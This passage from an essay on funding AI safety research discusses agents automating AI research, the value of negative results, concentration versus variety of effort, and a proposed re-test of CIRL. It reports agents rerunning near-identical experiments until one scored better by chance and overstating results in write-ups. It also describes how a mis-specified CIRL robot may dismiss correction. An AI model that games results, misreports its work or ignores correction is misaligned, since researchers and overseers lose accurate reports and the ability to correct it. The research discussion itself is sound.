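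*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tested directly whether models can invent new methods. Two models each had 3,000 hours of processor time to devise a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. The target was the gain from a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that gain, after adjusting for its slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results.

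A newer model, Fable 5.1, seemed to remember the human method from its training data. It tried to implement the method, got several negative results and gave up. This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to use agents for re-tests, because the agent dropped a method that people had already shown to work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, saw similar behaviour. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 for model usage. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, but they rejected reasonable hypotheses after small tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no such signal existed, which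 an author of the original paper called "a huge leap". The original authors rejected both agents' papers.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI-written work. But a second test of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, reproduced nearly all the same failures. Other studies also find that agents are uneven at planning research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' proposals match the broad directions researchers later take but do far worse on concrete approaches. In *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?*, several models between them predicted all eight hidden findings of one safety paper but only two of seven for another.

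A funder learns little from a negative result if the test, though cheap, often misses sound ideas. If an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, a negative result lowers this to 0.2 per cent when the test detects 98 per cent of sound ideas, but only to 7 per cent when it detects 30 per cent. A funder can check how good the agents running the tests are by including a method already known to work. If the agents report that it fails, their other negative results mean little.

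### Concentrating effort or spreading it

Some people want the field to concentrate on methods that work on current models. Developers are unlikely to switch to a very different kind of AI within a few years, so a method that requires one would probably come too late. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues against interpretability on the grounds that time is short, comparing it to studying fundamental physics to make a reactor safe two hours before somebody starts it. That comparison now looks too harsh, since interpretability researchers have found uses for their work on current models.

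The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen discusses proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in a September 2023 entry in the online notebook *Sporadica* (2024). He argues that the original project could be centralised because physicists already understood most of the relevant physics. He thinks researchers understand so little about AI safety that they should pursue very different ideas in many places at once, though some of the efforts could be large.

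The Manhattan Project supports Nielsen's case for variety better than he suggests. It developed three ways of enriching uranium and also produced plutonium, because its leaders did not know which would be ready in time. People with only a few years have to try approaches at once, rather than one after another as they could with decades to spare. But the deadline was also a reason to leave out the centrifuge, so a short deadline favours variety only among ideas that could produce results soon.

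Wentworth wants more people working on the hard problems, which is different from wanting more variety. He would recruit people with roughly a physics postdoc's technical knowledge and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. Another reviewer found much of the essay insightful but thought people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly. A separate community could protect slow work from pressure for quick results, but it would need some other way to tell whether it was making progress. Otherwise, it could keep a hopeless agenda going for years.

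### Five questions about CIRL

A funder considering a particular agenda can ask why work stopped, what would have to change, whether it has changed, what a re-test would cost and who still has the skills. CIRL, in which a robot learns a person's goal and treats correction as evidence about that goal, is a useful example because people said they left it because it fails too easily if designers misdescribe the problem.

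Suppose the designers allow for two goals, A and B, but the person wants something else. If each thing the person does is three times as likely under A as under B, then after ten observations the robot will consider A about 59,000 times as likely as B. It will be almost certain of a wrong goal, and it may dismiss a correction as the person's mistake.

For CIRL to work, the robot would need either a range of goals broad enough to include the right one or a way to detect that none of them fits. It would also need to handle that many goals with a feasible amount of computing. The Minecraft assistant showed that the computing problem has eased, and language models can represent many more goals than designers could list by hand when CIRL appeared in 2016. But nobody seems to have shown that such an assistant still accepts correction when the right goal is missing.

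A re-test could examine this by training assistants in a building game, removing the person's real goal from the goals that some of them consider, and counting how often each assistant stops when told to. At the average cost in *TasteVal*, 100 runs by agents would cost about $28,000. Two months of an expert's time to design the test and check the results would add about $38,000, at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used. The real cost could easily be several times higher, but it would still be small for a foundation.

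Researchers at Berkeley, where CIRL began, have continued to work on assistance games, so a funder does not need to pay a permanent group to preserve the skills. The answers support a single re-test, with those researchers advising and someone else judging the outcome. If the assistants ignore correction whenever the real goal is missing from those they consider, the original objection stands, and the funder should publish the result and wait for a better way to represent goals. If they usually accept correction, the next test should use an AI agent doing real office work, where misunderstanding someone can do more harm than in a game.
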